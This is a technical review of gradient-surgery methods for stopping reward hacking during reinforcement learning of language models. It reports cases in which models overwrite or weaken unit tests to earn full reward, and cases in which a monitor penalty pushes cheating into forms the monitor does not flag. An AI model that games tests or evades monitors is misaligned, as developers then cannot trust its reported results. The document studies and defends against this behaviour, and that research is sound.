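# What research on conflicting gradients predicts about reinforcement learning with safety constraints

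## The problem and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a task, a program or a second model gives each answer a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. A safety constraint requires that some behaviour not become more likely during this training, even where it would earn reward. One family of methods tries to meet this requirement by removing the part of the adjustment that would teach the unwanted behaviour. Researchers developed this technique, called gradient surgery, for models that learn several tasks at once, and most of the theory about it comes from that setting.

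Coding tasks show why someone would add a safety constraint to reinforcement learning. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems. A response earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every unit test, an automatic check that compares a program's output with the right answer. The model could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt told it to. A response that replaced the checks with harmless print statements earned 3.5, the same as a correct program, and the optimiser received only that score. Both models ended up routinely overwriting the test function.

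The sensible fix here is to remove write access, as Wu and Tang point out. They chose this setting because the cheating is easy to see, but loopholes also occur in real training environments. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. Suppose an engineer cannot close every loophole but can flag some of the tampered answers. The engineer would like to remove the part of each update that teaches tampering and keep the part that teaches programming. Deng, Huang and colleagues tried a similar approach in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). They estimate a set of trusted directions from a short run of clean training, then keep only the part of each later update that lies along those directions.

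Test tampering is a case of reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. The flaw exists because the reward is nearly always a proxy for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) formalises this by separating the true reward, which the developer cares about but cannot access, from the proxy reward that training maximises.

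The evidence does not show a simple rise in reward hacking. Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models do it more often. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, a low rate in a finished model does not show what was required to achieve it.

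### From a reward to a gradient

Write θ for the model's parameters, x for a prompt and y for a response. The model gives every possible response a probability, π(y | x; θ), and this rule for producing responses is the policy. R(x, y) is the reward for a single response. Training tries to raise the average,

R(θ) = E[R(x, y)],

where E is the average over training prompts and over responses that the policy itself produces. The task gradient g is the direction in parameter space that raises R(θ) fastest. It is a list of numbers, one for each parameter.

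Computing g takes a trick, because nobody can sum over all possible responses. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the steps. For one prompt, the average reward is the sum over responses of π(y | x; θ) R(x, y), and its gradient is the sum of R(x, y) ∇π(y | x; θ), where ∇ means "the gradient of". That sum is not an average over the policy's responses, so sampling cannot estimate it directly. But the gradient of a positive function equals the function times the gradient of its logarithm: ∇π = π ∇log π. Putting this in restores the missing probability, and the sum becomes an average again:

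g = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x; θ)].

This is the policy gradient. The term ∇log π(y | x; θ) is the direction that makes response y more likely. To estimate the gradient, we sample responses, weight each one's direction by its reward and take the mean. The update is θ ← θ + ηg, where the learning rate η is a small positive number.

Estimates made this way are noisy. The usual remedy, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) summarizes, is to subtract a baseline from the reward, so that each response is weighted by how far its reward is above or below the baseline. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and ∇log π therefore averages to zero. Wu and Tang used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), whose baseline is the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt.

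The recipe works for anything that gives a response a number. Let M(x, y) be a misbehaviour measure, say 1 if a monitor flags the response as tampering and 0 if it does not. Its average M(θ) is the rate of flagged tampering, and

m = E[M(x, y) ∇log π(y | x; θ)]

is the misbehaviour gradient, the direction that raises that rate fastest. The sign convention from here on is that training raises R and keeps M down. Both g and m point uphill, g towards something the engineer wants and m towards something the engineer does not.

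### When the two gradients conflict

A small step along g changes M(θ) by about η(g·m), where g·m is the inner product, calculated by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. Gradient conflict occurs when g·m is positive, meaning that the step that improves the task score also teaches tampering. The estimate holds only to first order and gets worse as steps get longer.

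In a toy version of the coding task, the policy has three possible responses and one adjustable score for each. A response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The example uses Wu and Tang's rewards and invented probabilities. For this policy, each entry of g is the response's probability times its reward minus the average reward, and m is computed the same way with M in place of R.

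| Response | R | M | Early probability | Early g | Early m | Later probability | Later g | Later m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 3.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.6 | 0.54 | −0.06 |
| Tampered tests | 3.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Wrong program that compiles | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.48 | −0.08 | 0.3 | −0.63 | −0.03 |

Early on, g·m is about 0.058. With η = 0.1, one step raises the tampering rate from 10% to roughly 10.6%. Later, with the same reward and monitor, the model solves most problems honestly, g·m is about −0.005, and there is no longer a conflict. Tampering still earns full marks, but correct programs now hold so much of the probability that a step along g increases their share and slightly reduces the share of tampered answers.

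Multi-task learning uses the opposite sign for this test because it treats every objective as a loss to minimize. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two loss gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. Here the two losses are −R(θ) and M(θ), with gradients −g and m. Their inner product is −(g·m), which is negative exactly when g·m is positive. In the early columns of the table, the cosine between g and m is 0.81, so the cosine between the two loss gradients is −0.81. An engineer who applies the "negative cosine" test to g and m without flipping the sign will edit the updates that were already reducing tampering and leave the harmful ones unchanged.

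### What carries over from multi-task learning

Yu and colleagues built their method, PCGrad, for a model whose goal is good average performance across tasks. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the component that opposes the other, then adds the results. The calculation needs only two vectors of the same dimension, so the second objective can be a tampering rate instead of another task. Yu and colleagues also note that the method applies directly to policy gradients. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) treats helpfulness and safety as separate objectives, on the grounds that pushing hard on one often degrades the other.

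The reason for the edit carries over less well. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does no harm by itself, since the sum of the task gradients is the correct direction for the summed loss. They expect trouble when the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and curvature is high, meaning that the slopes change quickly along the step. The step then helps the dominant task less than the gradients predict and harms the other task more. PCGrad is designed to correct this, and its goal is still to minimise the summed loss. The engineer with the tampering model wants to avoid the conflict itself, whatever the curvature, rather than minimise the sum faster.

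The two objectives should therefore not have equal standing. When they are added as equals, solving a few more problems can offset a little more tampering. Methods for fine-tuning language models differ on this. At each conflict, *NeuronGuard* (2026) randomly chooses whether to correct the task gradient or the safety gradient, so that neither is systematically favoured. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) alters only the task gradient, which fits the engineer's case better because the safety objective has priority there.

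M is also only a proxy for the harm the engineer wants to prevent. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this problem into its experiments. In one environment, the model solves a number puzzle and returns both a solution and a test for it. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears only once, or changing the puzzle to an easier one. The monitor flags only the fake test, and penalizing flagged answers led the model to delete the check instead. Let h be the gradient of the full harm, flagged or not. An update at right angles to m satisfies g·m = 0, which places no limit on g·h. The problem is milder in multi-task learning because a task's loss is usually close to what the developer wants to lower.

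Supervised multi-task learning uses fixed training examples, but in reinforcement learning the average E is taken over the current policy's own responses, so each update also changes the data that determine the next g and m. In the table, a conflict with a cosine of 0.81 vanished because the policy had changed. Wu and Tang's models shifted in roughly the opposite direction, from failed tampering to honest attempts and then, when honest reward stayed scarce, to successful tampering. An estimate of m from step 10 may therefore be a poor guide at step 30. If no response in a batch is flagged, the sampled estimate of m is zero and there is nothing to subtract.

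### Pareto optimality, Pareto stationarity and scalarization

When two objectives conflict, no single point is best for both, so the theory needs other definitions of a good stopping point. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) gives the standard ones.

A setting of the parameters is Pareto optimal if no other setting is at least as good on every objective and better on one. For example, a model that solves 60% of problems and tampers on 2% is Pareto optimal if every setting that solves more also tampers more, and every setting that tampers less also solves less.

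Pareto stationarity is the weaker, local condition that no small step improves every objective at once, to first order. Hu and colleagues call a point Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the loss gradients is zero there, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. For the losses −R and M, this means g and m point in exactly the same direction or one of them is zero. If g = (2, 1) and m = (4, 2), any small step that raises the reward raises misbehaviour by twice as much.

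Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary. The reverse requires convex (roughly bowl-shaped) losses, and even then the point may be only weakly optimal, meaning that no other point improves every objective at once. Neural network losses are not convex, and with a safety objective, a Pareto stationary point can be far from optimal. For example, a model that answers every prompt with an empty file never tampers, so M is at its minimum and m is zero. That makes the point Pareto stationary even though the model solves nothing.

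Scalarization avoids the question by turning the objectives into one weighted sum. With a safety objective the sum is R(θ) − λM(θ), where λ is the size of the penalty, and the update follows g − λm. In the coding task, λ = 3 cuts the value of a tampered answer from 3.5 to 0.5, no more than a wrong program that compiles. Somebody has to choose λ, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* criticises such weightings as ad hoc. Still, a penalty and a projection are closer than they look. Both subtract a multiple of m from g; the penalty fixes the multiple in advance, while projection works it out afresh at each step from g and m. (A constrained Markov decision process puts a ceiling on M instead.)

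An engineer who edits updates in this way needs answers to three questions. How much does the edit reduce task reward, compared with training that ignores M and with training that uses a well-chosen penalty? Where does training stop, and is that point Pareto optimal, only Pareto stationary, or neither? What else in the model changes while g·m stays at zero, given that M covers only part of what the engineer is worried about?

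## Estimating the direction to be avoided

All three questions assume that m is known, but an engineer has to estimate it. This estimate is called a misbehaviour direction, and errors in it limit what any projection can achieve.

### Sources of a direction

A safety loss gives the most direct estimate of m. It rises as the model behaves worse on a small set of trusted examples, so its gradient points roughly the way m does. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 safety examples and measures how far the model's predictions on them have drifted from those of the original, safety-trained model. It recomputes the gradient on a fresh batch at every step, which keeps the direction current as the parameters change. The pool of examples stays fixed, though, and a set of refused requests contains no examples of test tampering. The drift is also zero before training begins, so the gradient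 of this loss starts at zero, and in the early steps the gradient reflects any change in the predictions, harmful or not.

If a monitor flags responses during training, the engineer can estimate m from the run itself by averaging ∇log π over the flagged responses and subtracting, as a baseline, the average over unflagged responses to the same prompts. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the gradients of individual responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The gradients had a length of about 0.1, which fell to about 0.01 after subtracting the mean for the same prompt. Without a baseline, an average over a few flagged responses will mostly reflect what all the responses have in common.

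This direction is estimated from the latest batch, but the monitor can become less accurate as training proceeds. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to overwrite a test function on LeetCode programming problems. A second language model, used as a judge, identified cheating with 67% accuracy on held-out data but only about 50% during training. It still caught 85–95% of the cheating, so most of its errors were false alarms. In runs where cheating became established, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first and last ten steps. There were few such runs, but in one of them the responses had grown unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long responses.

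The definition of the flagged behaviour also matters. When the experimenters used perfect labels to drop every cheating response from the updates, cheating still rose to 0.9%. Correct answers that also overwrote the tests had stayed in the training data and become more common. A direction built only from successful cheats could also miss these answers.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, need very few labels. They compute each response's gradient on adapters (small trainable matrices added to the model), compress it, and sort the responses into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for an expert, then inspects 16 responses near the centre of each cluster to decide which cluster contains the cheating. On code, this method reached an F1 score (which combines the share of flags that are right with the share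 of cases caught) of about 80%, against about 10% for a monitor that read the model's reasoning. They used the clusters to filter training data, but the difference between the clusters' average gradients could also serve as a misbehaviour direction. The method needs a mixture of behaviours, and its F1 dropped once more than 90% of responses cheated.

A steering vector needs no labels from the training run. The engineer writes pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest, records the model's internal activations on each text, and averages the differences. Wu and Tang computed a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs that had nothing to do with coding. It ranked a cheating response above a non-cheating one 97% of the time, compared with 51–57% for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. The direction also changed little during RL, with a cosine similarity of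 at least 0.99 between the original model's direction and those from the RL-trained versions. Wu and Tang used the direction to score responses and reduced the reward of suspicious ones, so this is evidence about detection rather than projection.

A steering vector d is a direction in activation space, but projection needs a direction in parameter space. For a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, the gradient of the score d·(Wa) with respect to W is the matrix daᵀ, where each entry is one entry of d times one entry of a. Averaging this matrix over many inputs gives a parameter direction. Alternatively, the engineer can compute ∇log π for each text in a pair and average the differences over many pairs. Both directions depend on the current parameters, so the parameter direction can change even if d is stable.

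Deng and colleagues take the reverse approach with their trusted directions. This approach needs some training data without loopholes, and the directions also become outdated as training goes on. Even in clean training, the leading update directions at steps 20 and 80 had a similarity of only about 0.8, and in runs that learned to cheat it was about 0.2 lower. Deng and colleagues report positive early results from refreshing the trusted directions during training.

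### What a wrong estimate costs

Let u be the unit vector along the true m, and let v be the engineer's estimate, also of length one, with cosine c between them. Then

v = c u + √(1 − c²) e,

where e is the direction of the error, at right angles to u. Split the task gradient in the same way, g = a u + r, where a is the harmful component and r is everything else. If r is unrelated to the error, so that r·e = 0, then g·v = ac. Projection subtracts ac v from g, and the harmful component that remains is

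a − ac · c = a(1 − c²).

At c = 0.9, 19% of the harmful component remains, and at c = 0.5, 75% does. Other things equal, tampering therefore takes about five times as many steps to rise by a given amount at c = 0.9 as it would without the subtraction, but only about a third more at c = 0.5. Leaving 5% or less requires c to be at least 0.975. The subtraction also adds an unintended push against e of size ac√(1 − c²), which is 0.39a at c = 0.9 and 0.43a at c = 0.5.

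Sample size limits c. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, approximate the expected cosine between a batch gradient and the true one as

c₀ / √(1 + N/B),

where B is the number of responses and N is the noise scale, the variance of a single-response estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. The ceiling c₀ is the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach, and it is below 1 if the estimator is biased. They derived this for the task gradient, but m has the same form with M in place of the reward. With no bias, the surviving share is therefore about N/(B + N), so leaving 20% takes four times N responses. For a rare behaviour, N grows roughly as one over its frequency, which means that the number of flagged responses is what counts. Wu and Tang generated 256 responses per step; if 1% of them tampered, a batch would contain two or three examples.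 Wei and colleagues' upper bound on N also grows in proportion to the number of actions in a response, so long agent tasks may need still more data.

More data does not fix a biased monitor, and the bias can slow learning of the task even when it does not increase tampering. Suppose that, in the early columns of the toy table, the monitor catches every tampered answer but also flags half of the correct programs. Its direction still has a cosine of 0.93 with m. With η = 0.1, an unedited step raises the rate of correct programs by 0.58 percentage points. Projecting out the true m cuts that gain to 0.39 points, and projecting out the monitor's direction cuts it to 0.13. Tampering falls slightly, so a safety metric would not reveal the problem. The 1 − c² formula does not account for this loss because it assumes that r is unrelated to the error, whereas the monitor's mistakes lie along a direction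 that raises the task reward.

Estimating g and m from the same responses also breaks the assumption. The noise from each tampered, high-scoring response enters both estimates with the same sign, which inflates g·v. Using separate responses for the two estimates avoids this but leaves a smaller sample for each.

### Conflicts that are only noise

The cosine between two unrelated vectors with n entries typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million parameters. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) illustrates how quickly the cosine between random vectors approaches zero as the dimension grows. Because the cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, a rule that projects whenever g·v is positive will apply on about half of all steps even if the reward and the misbehaviour are unrelated.

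Each of these chance projections does little harm, since at a cosine of 0.001 it subtracts a vector a thousandth as long as g. Missing a real but weak conflict is a bigger problem. If the noise in g·v has a standard deviation as large as its true value, the sign is wrong on about one step in six, and the rule then leaves the whole harmful component in the update.

Chance also makes conflict counts easy to misread. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUPO*, compared gradients from different prompts in the same GRPO batches and found that 262 of 563 pairs, or 46.5%, had a negative cosine. They treat these as real conflicts between prompts and note that high-conflict batches tended to give smaller improvements. But chance alone would give about 282 negative pairs, slightly more than they found. Noise could explain the second finding too, because a noisy batch would produce both more negative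 pairs and a worse update. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation*, interpret a 53.8% share of negative inner products as confirmation of an "intrinsic conflict" between two training objectives, although chance alone would give about 50%. They acknowledge in an appendix that for one of the eight models they tested, the conflict is often just noise. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that whether gradients conflicted did not correlate well with how well multi-task models performed.

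A small cosine can still reflect real alignment or conflict. In the 2018 simulations, two noisy copies of the same vector stayed detectably aligned in high dimensions because their noise terms were nearly at right angles. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02 between the user-task and safety loss gradients on clean data, and it fell steadily to −0.16 as they raised the share of harmful examples to 100%. Such a trend is much better evidence than a count of signs. For a single run, an engineer can shuffle the monitor's flags among responses to the same prompt, recompute g·v many times, and check whether the original value stands out from the shuffled ones. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) used another benchmark, the similarity between gradients from different samples.

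### A steering vector that worked for the wrong reason

In July 2026, a researcher with a single graphics card tested whether a steering vector could replace labels in the LeetCode environment from *Steering RL Training*, again with Qwen3-4B. The vector came from about 20 pairs of cheating and clean solutions. The experiment used gradient routing, which sends updates from suspicious responses into a part of the model that the developer later deletes.

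Routing reduced cheating even when the direction had no apparent connection to it. The cheating rate after training was 32% without routing and zero with routing on the intended vector. A vector contrasting vampires with werewolves also reduced it to zero, and a random direction reduced it to 9%.

This happened because the researcher had added four cheating solutions from another source, and no honest ones, to each batch for the first 30 steps to make the model discover the loophole sooner. The vectors therefore only had to separate imported text from the model's own, which almost any meaningful direction could do.

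The researcher then removed the imported examples and tested several directions as classifiers on responses from a run in which the model found the loophole by itself. The scores below are F-scores weighted towards precision, where 1 is perfect. The residual stream is the set of activations passed from layer to layer.

| Source of the direction | Residual stream | Weight gradients | Inside the adapter | Adapter output |
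|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Pairs the model wrote | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Vampires vs werewolves | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fitted on true labels | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

No label-free vector scored above 0.45. In the weight gradients, where projection operates, the placebo scored higher than the hand-written pairs and almost as high as the model-written pairs. True labels helped a lot in the residual stream and the weight gradients, but even there a single direction was far from a perfect classifier.

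Differences in the models and measures may explain the apparent conflict with Wu and Tang's 97% ranking score. Precision depends heavily on how rare cheating is, whereas a ranking score does not. If 1% of responses cheat and the scores form two bell curves of equal width, a direction with a 97% ranking score that catches half of the cheats will raise about four false alarms for every five hits. Wu and Tang also scored responses from the whole of training, including the long period when cheating was common.

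The same researcher had partial success using the vectors to initialize two adapters, one pointing towards cheating and the other away from it, with no routing rule. After training, deleting the first adapter cut the cheating rate from 52.9% to 19.5%, while the model solved 17% of problems honestly. Reversing the signs gave 22% cheating and 15% honest solutions, so most of the drop may have had little to do with the adapters' starting directions. The runs lasted 30 steps, with about 32 responses per step, and the evaluation's 32 prompts were too few to settle such a small difference between the two setups.

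Only some of this applies to projection, because routing has to classify individual responses while projection needs an average. For a direction v in gradient space, the gap between the mean scores of cheating and other responses is proportional to v·m. A classifier needs that gap to be large compared with the spread of individual scores, but a projection can work with a direction that classifies individual responses poorly. The low scores therefore do not rule out projecting with a steering vector, but they give little reason to trust one without labels, especially when a vector about werewolves scores nearly as well. The confound applies fully, because imported examples would contaminate a misbehaviour direction in the same way.

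### Checks to run

Precision on held-out responses from the current policy should be measured first, using labels that were not used to fit the direction. A second check is to estimate the direction separately on each half of the labelled responses. If noise is the only error, the cosine between the two estimates is about c², so one minus that cosine is the share of the harmful component that either estimate would leave behind. A cosine of 0.5 means that each half leaves 50%, and the two combined leave about 33%. This test cannot detect errors that the monitor makes consistently, because they appear in both halves.

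A full training run with a random direction of the same length is a useful control. In high dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with g, so projecting it out should change almost nothing. If cheating falls anyway, as it did in the July experiment, something else in the set-up is responsible. The irrelevant but meaningful direction is a harder test. It should be made from the same number of text pairs and with the same processing as the real direction, and the real direction should reduce cheating clearly more over several random seeds.

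The direction needs re-estimating during training. An engineer can compare the cosine between the old and new estimates with the split-half cosine to tell real change from sampling noise. Successful suppression makes re-estimation harder because it leaves few new examples to flag. The engineer can add saved examples, recomputing their gradients with the current parameters. Because an older policy generated these examples, pairing them with honest responses saved at the same time keeps the direction from reflecting the age of the text.

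## Choosing a projection rule and computing one step

After estimating m, the engineer has to choose a rule for using it in each update. The rules differ in how much of g they keep and in whether they also reduce misbehaviour. All of them treat m as exact, so any error in the estimate adds to any error from the rule itself.

### One-sided projection

The simplest rule changes the task gradient only when there is a conflict:

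1. Compute g and m at the current parameters.
2. If g·m is zero or negative, keep g as it is.
3. If g·m is positive, replace g with g' = g − (g·m / |m|²) m.
4. Take the step θ ← θ + ηg'.

The subtracted vector is the part of g that lies along m. The remainder, g', satisfies g'·m = 0, so the step leaves M unchanged to first order. The main argument for the rule is that g' is the closest vector to g that does not raise M to first order. The rule also has no weight to choose. Measuring misbehaviour in percent instead of as a fraction makes m a hundred times longer but does not change g'.

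For a worked example, let the model have two parameters, x and y, with

R = −½[(x − 2)² + (y − 1)²] and M = ½x².

Reward is highest at (2, 1) and misbehaviour is lowest where x = 0. At the point (1, 0), g = (1, 1) and m = (1, 0). Their inner product is 1 and |m|² is 1, so g' = (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). With η = 0.1, the unedited step leads to (1.1, 0.1), which raises R by 0.19 and M by 0.105. The projected step leads to (1, 0.1), which raises R by 0.095, half as much as the unedited step, and leaves M unchanged.

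### What the projection costs the task

Along any direction d, the reward rises at a first-order rate of g·d. For the unedited step this is |g|². For the projected step it is

g·g' = |g|² − (g·m)² / |m|² = |g|²(1 − cos²φ) = |g|² sin²φ,

where φ is the angle between g and m. At a fixed learning rate, the reward therefore rises at sin²φ of its former rate. One factor of sin φ is there because g' is shorter than g, and the other because g' points in a different direction. If the engineer stretches g' back to the length of g, only the second factor remains.

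| Cosine of g and m | Angle φ | Reward rate at the same η | Reward rate with the step rescaled | Steps for the same gain at the same η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 99% | 99.5% | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 75% | 87% | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 19% | 44% | 5.3 |

Projection loses a larger share of the gain per step as the conflict gets stronger, though the loss is negligible for weak conflicts. The strongest conflict that Yi and colleagues measured had a cosine of magnitude 0.16, at which projection would lose 2.6% of the gain. In the early columns of the toy coding table, the magnitude was 0.81 and the loss was 66%.

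But tampering would have earned part of that lost reward. In the same toy example, projection cut the growth rate of correct programs by about a third and the rate of reward gain by about two thirds. A slower reward curve can therefore overstate how much projection has slowed honest learning.

Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. If projection shortens the gradient by a similar factor for many steps, Adam largely undoes the shortening, and the effect of projection is closer to the values in the rescaled column. The resulting longer steps also magnify any noise left in g'.

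### Adding a restoring term

One-sided projection can stop M from rising, but it does not bring M back down after a rise. A restoring term does this by adding a step against m:

d = g' − ρm,

where ρ is a positive number. To first order, one step now changes M by −ηρ|m|² during a conflict. The price is a further ηρ(g·m) of reward, so the reward stops rising altogether once ρ reaches |g|² sin²φ / (g·m).

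Yi and colleagues use this rule with ρ = 1 by default and add the restoring term at every step, even when the gradients don't conflict. In the worked example, reward stops rising at ρ = 1, while ρ = 0.5 gives d = (−0.5, 1) and reward rises at a quarter of its original rate. Unlike the projection, the restoring term depends on the units of M, so a value of ρ that suits one misbehaviour measure may be far too large for another.

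### Rules that treat the objectives alike

PCGrad, the two-sided rule of Yu and colleagues, also edits the safety gradient. In a conflict it computes g' as before, computes

m' = m − (g·m / |g|²) g,

and steps along g' − m'. Without a conflict it steps along g − m. Because m' is at right angles to g, subtracting it costs no reward to first order. PCGrad therefore keeps the same reward rate as one-sided projection, |g|² sin²φ, and also lowers M at a rate of |m|² sin²φ.

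PCGrad's built-in restoring term weakens when the engineer needs it most, as the conflict between the gradients grows. At a cosine of 0.9, PCGrad has removed 81% of the push against misbehaviour. Yi and colleagues give safety priority by using a restoring term that keeps its full strength at any angle.

With more than two objectives, PCGrad works as follows:

1. Make a copy of each objective's loss gradient.
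2. For each copy, go through the other objectives in random order.
3. If the copy, as edited so far, has a negative inner product with another objective's original gradient, subtract its component along that gradient.
4. Add up the edited copies.

The order matters because a later subtraction can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. Shuffling keeps any one objective from always coming last, though it has no effect when there are only two objectives.

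An engineer with several misbehaviour measures faces the same difficulty, and shuffling does not solve it. Suppose g = (1, 1), m₁ = (1, 0) and m₂ = (−1, 2). Projecting against m₁ and then m₂ gives (0.4, 0.2), which raises the first kind of misbehaviour. The opposite order gives (0, 0.6), which raises the second. The remedy is to find the vector closest to g that raises neither, a version of what Hu and colleagues call projection onto the dual cone. Here that vector is zero. Since g = 1.5m₁ + 0.5m₂, every small step that raises the reward also raises at least one kind of misbehaviour, which is not apparent from either sequence of single projections.

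The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the objectives' gradients. For g and −m, this means:

1. Compute α = g·(g + m) / |g + m|², and clip it to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Step along d = (1 − α)g − αm.

In a conflict, d·g and −d·m both equal |d|², so reward rises and misbehaviour falls at the same rate. This rule needs no weight either, but it can make very little progress. Hu and colleagues tested it on an image classifier trained jointly by ten clients, where an attacker sent a reversed copy of one client's gradient. MGDA assigned the two opposing gradients weights of nearly one half each, the update became very short, and accuracy fell. When g and m are almost parallel, −m shortens the update in the same way as the attacker's gradient.

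A related problem arises when few responses tamper. In that case m is short, and in a conflict MGDA's step d is always shorter than m. Rescaling d does not help much, because the cosine of the angle between d and the task gradient g is |d|/|g|, so a very short d is almost at right angles to g.

Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent (CAGrad), which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, introduced, stays closer to the average gradient. With g₀ = (g − m)/2, it solves

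maximise the smaller of d·g and −d·m, subject to |d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|.

The constant c sets the size of a ball around g₀, and the rule looks inside that ball for the step with the best worst-case improvement. Solving this directly would mean searching over every parameter in the model, so Liu and colleagues search over the objectives' weights instead:

1. For a weight w between 0 and 1, let g_w = wg − (1 − w)m.
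2. Find the w that minimises g_w·g₀ + c|g₀||g_w|.
3. Step along d = g₀ + c|g₀| g_w / |g_w|.

Setting c = 0 gives the plain average, and a very large c gives MGDA's direction. Liu and colleagues keep c below 1 so that training converges to a stationary point of the average loss, whereas MGDA and PCGrad can stop at other Pareto stationary points.

The ball is a weakness for a safety constraint because it can contain only steps that raise misbehaviour. If g = (10, 10), m = (1, 0) and c = 0.5, then g₀ = (4.5, 5) and the ball has a radius of about 3.4. Every vector in it has a positive first entry, so every step CAGrad can choose raises misbehaviour. Liu and colleagues note that the ball can be centred on another gradient. A ball centred on g contains a step that does not raise M only if c is at least cos φ.

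In the worked example, the rules give the following steps. The rates are per unit of learning rate.

| Rule | Step direction | Rate of change of R | Rate of change of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| One-sided projection | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| One-sided with restoring term, ρ = 0.5 | (−0.5, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| PCGrad | (−0.5, 1.5) | 1 | −0.5 |
| MGDA | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
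| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (−0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The steps from MGDA, CAGrad and the restoring-term rule happen to point in the same direction here and differ only in length. For a constraint that takes priority, one-sided projection with a small restoring term seems the best default, because the engineer can set the push against misbehaviour separately and that push does not weaken as the conflict gets worse.

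### Working with subspaces

A single direction may not describe the misbehaviour well. If the columns of a matrix V are k directions of length one, at right angles to each other, the engineer can remove all of them with

g' = g − VVᵀg.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, applied gradient projection to models that refuse harmless requests because they look risky. They computed gradients for harmful prompts paired with refusals and found the main directions using a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the data they account for. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten directions accounted for 78% of the squared length of 200 such gradients. They then removed these directions only from the gradients of harmless, risky-looking prompts, so the model could still learn refusals from the harmful ones.

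The formula for the progress lost to projection still holds, with φ now the angle between g and the subspace. Adding directions to the subspace can only reduce what is left of g. This rule also applies regardless of the sign of the conflict, so it removes movement that would have reduced the unwanted behaviour as well as movement that would have increased it.

Deng and colleagues do the opposite and keep only their trusted directions. For each weight matrix, these are the K leading output directions of the change made by clean training, found by singular value decomposition. With these directions as the columns of U, every later gradient G of that matrix becomes

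UΛUᵀG,

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of weights proportional to the singular values and adding up to one. The weights make this more than a projection. If K = 10 and the singular values are equal, each trusted component shrinks to a tenth of its size, so with plain gradient steps some of the slowdown in reward hacking would come from a lower effective learning rate. A small K restricts the model more tightly, and a large K leaves more room for learning and for shortcuts.

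This approach needs no estimate of m, so it is attractive when nobody knows what form the misbehaviour will take. But it gives no guarantee about g·m, because any part of m inside the trusted subspace stays in the update.

### Three ways that misbehaviour can still rise

The condition g'·m = 0 only constrains the slope of M at the starting point, so M can still rise if it curves upwards along the step. For example, if M = x + ½y², then m = (1, 0) at the origin. A step of 0.5 along y is perpendicular to m but raises M by ½(0.5)² = 0.125. Five steps of 0.1, with m recomputed before each projection, raise M by just under 0.025 in total. The rise per step grows with the square of the step length, so covering the same distance in steps a fifth as long cuts the total rise to about a fifth.

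A restoring term can also offset this leak. With η = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, the single long step ends at (−0.125, 0.5), where M is zero again.

Curvature matters most when the model starts out safe. If M is at its minimum, m is zero, so there is nothing to project against. With M = ½x² and x = 0, a step of 0.1 along x raises M to 0.005 before any conflict appears. One-sided projection then blocks further movement in that direction but leaves M at 0.005.

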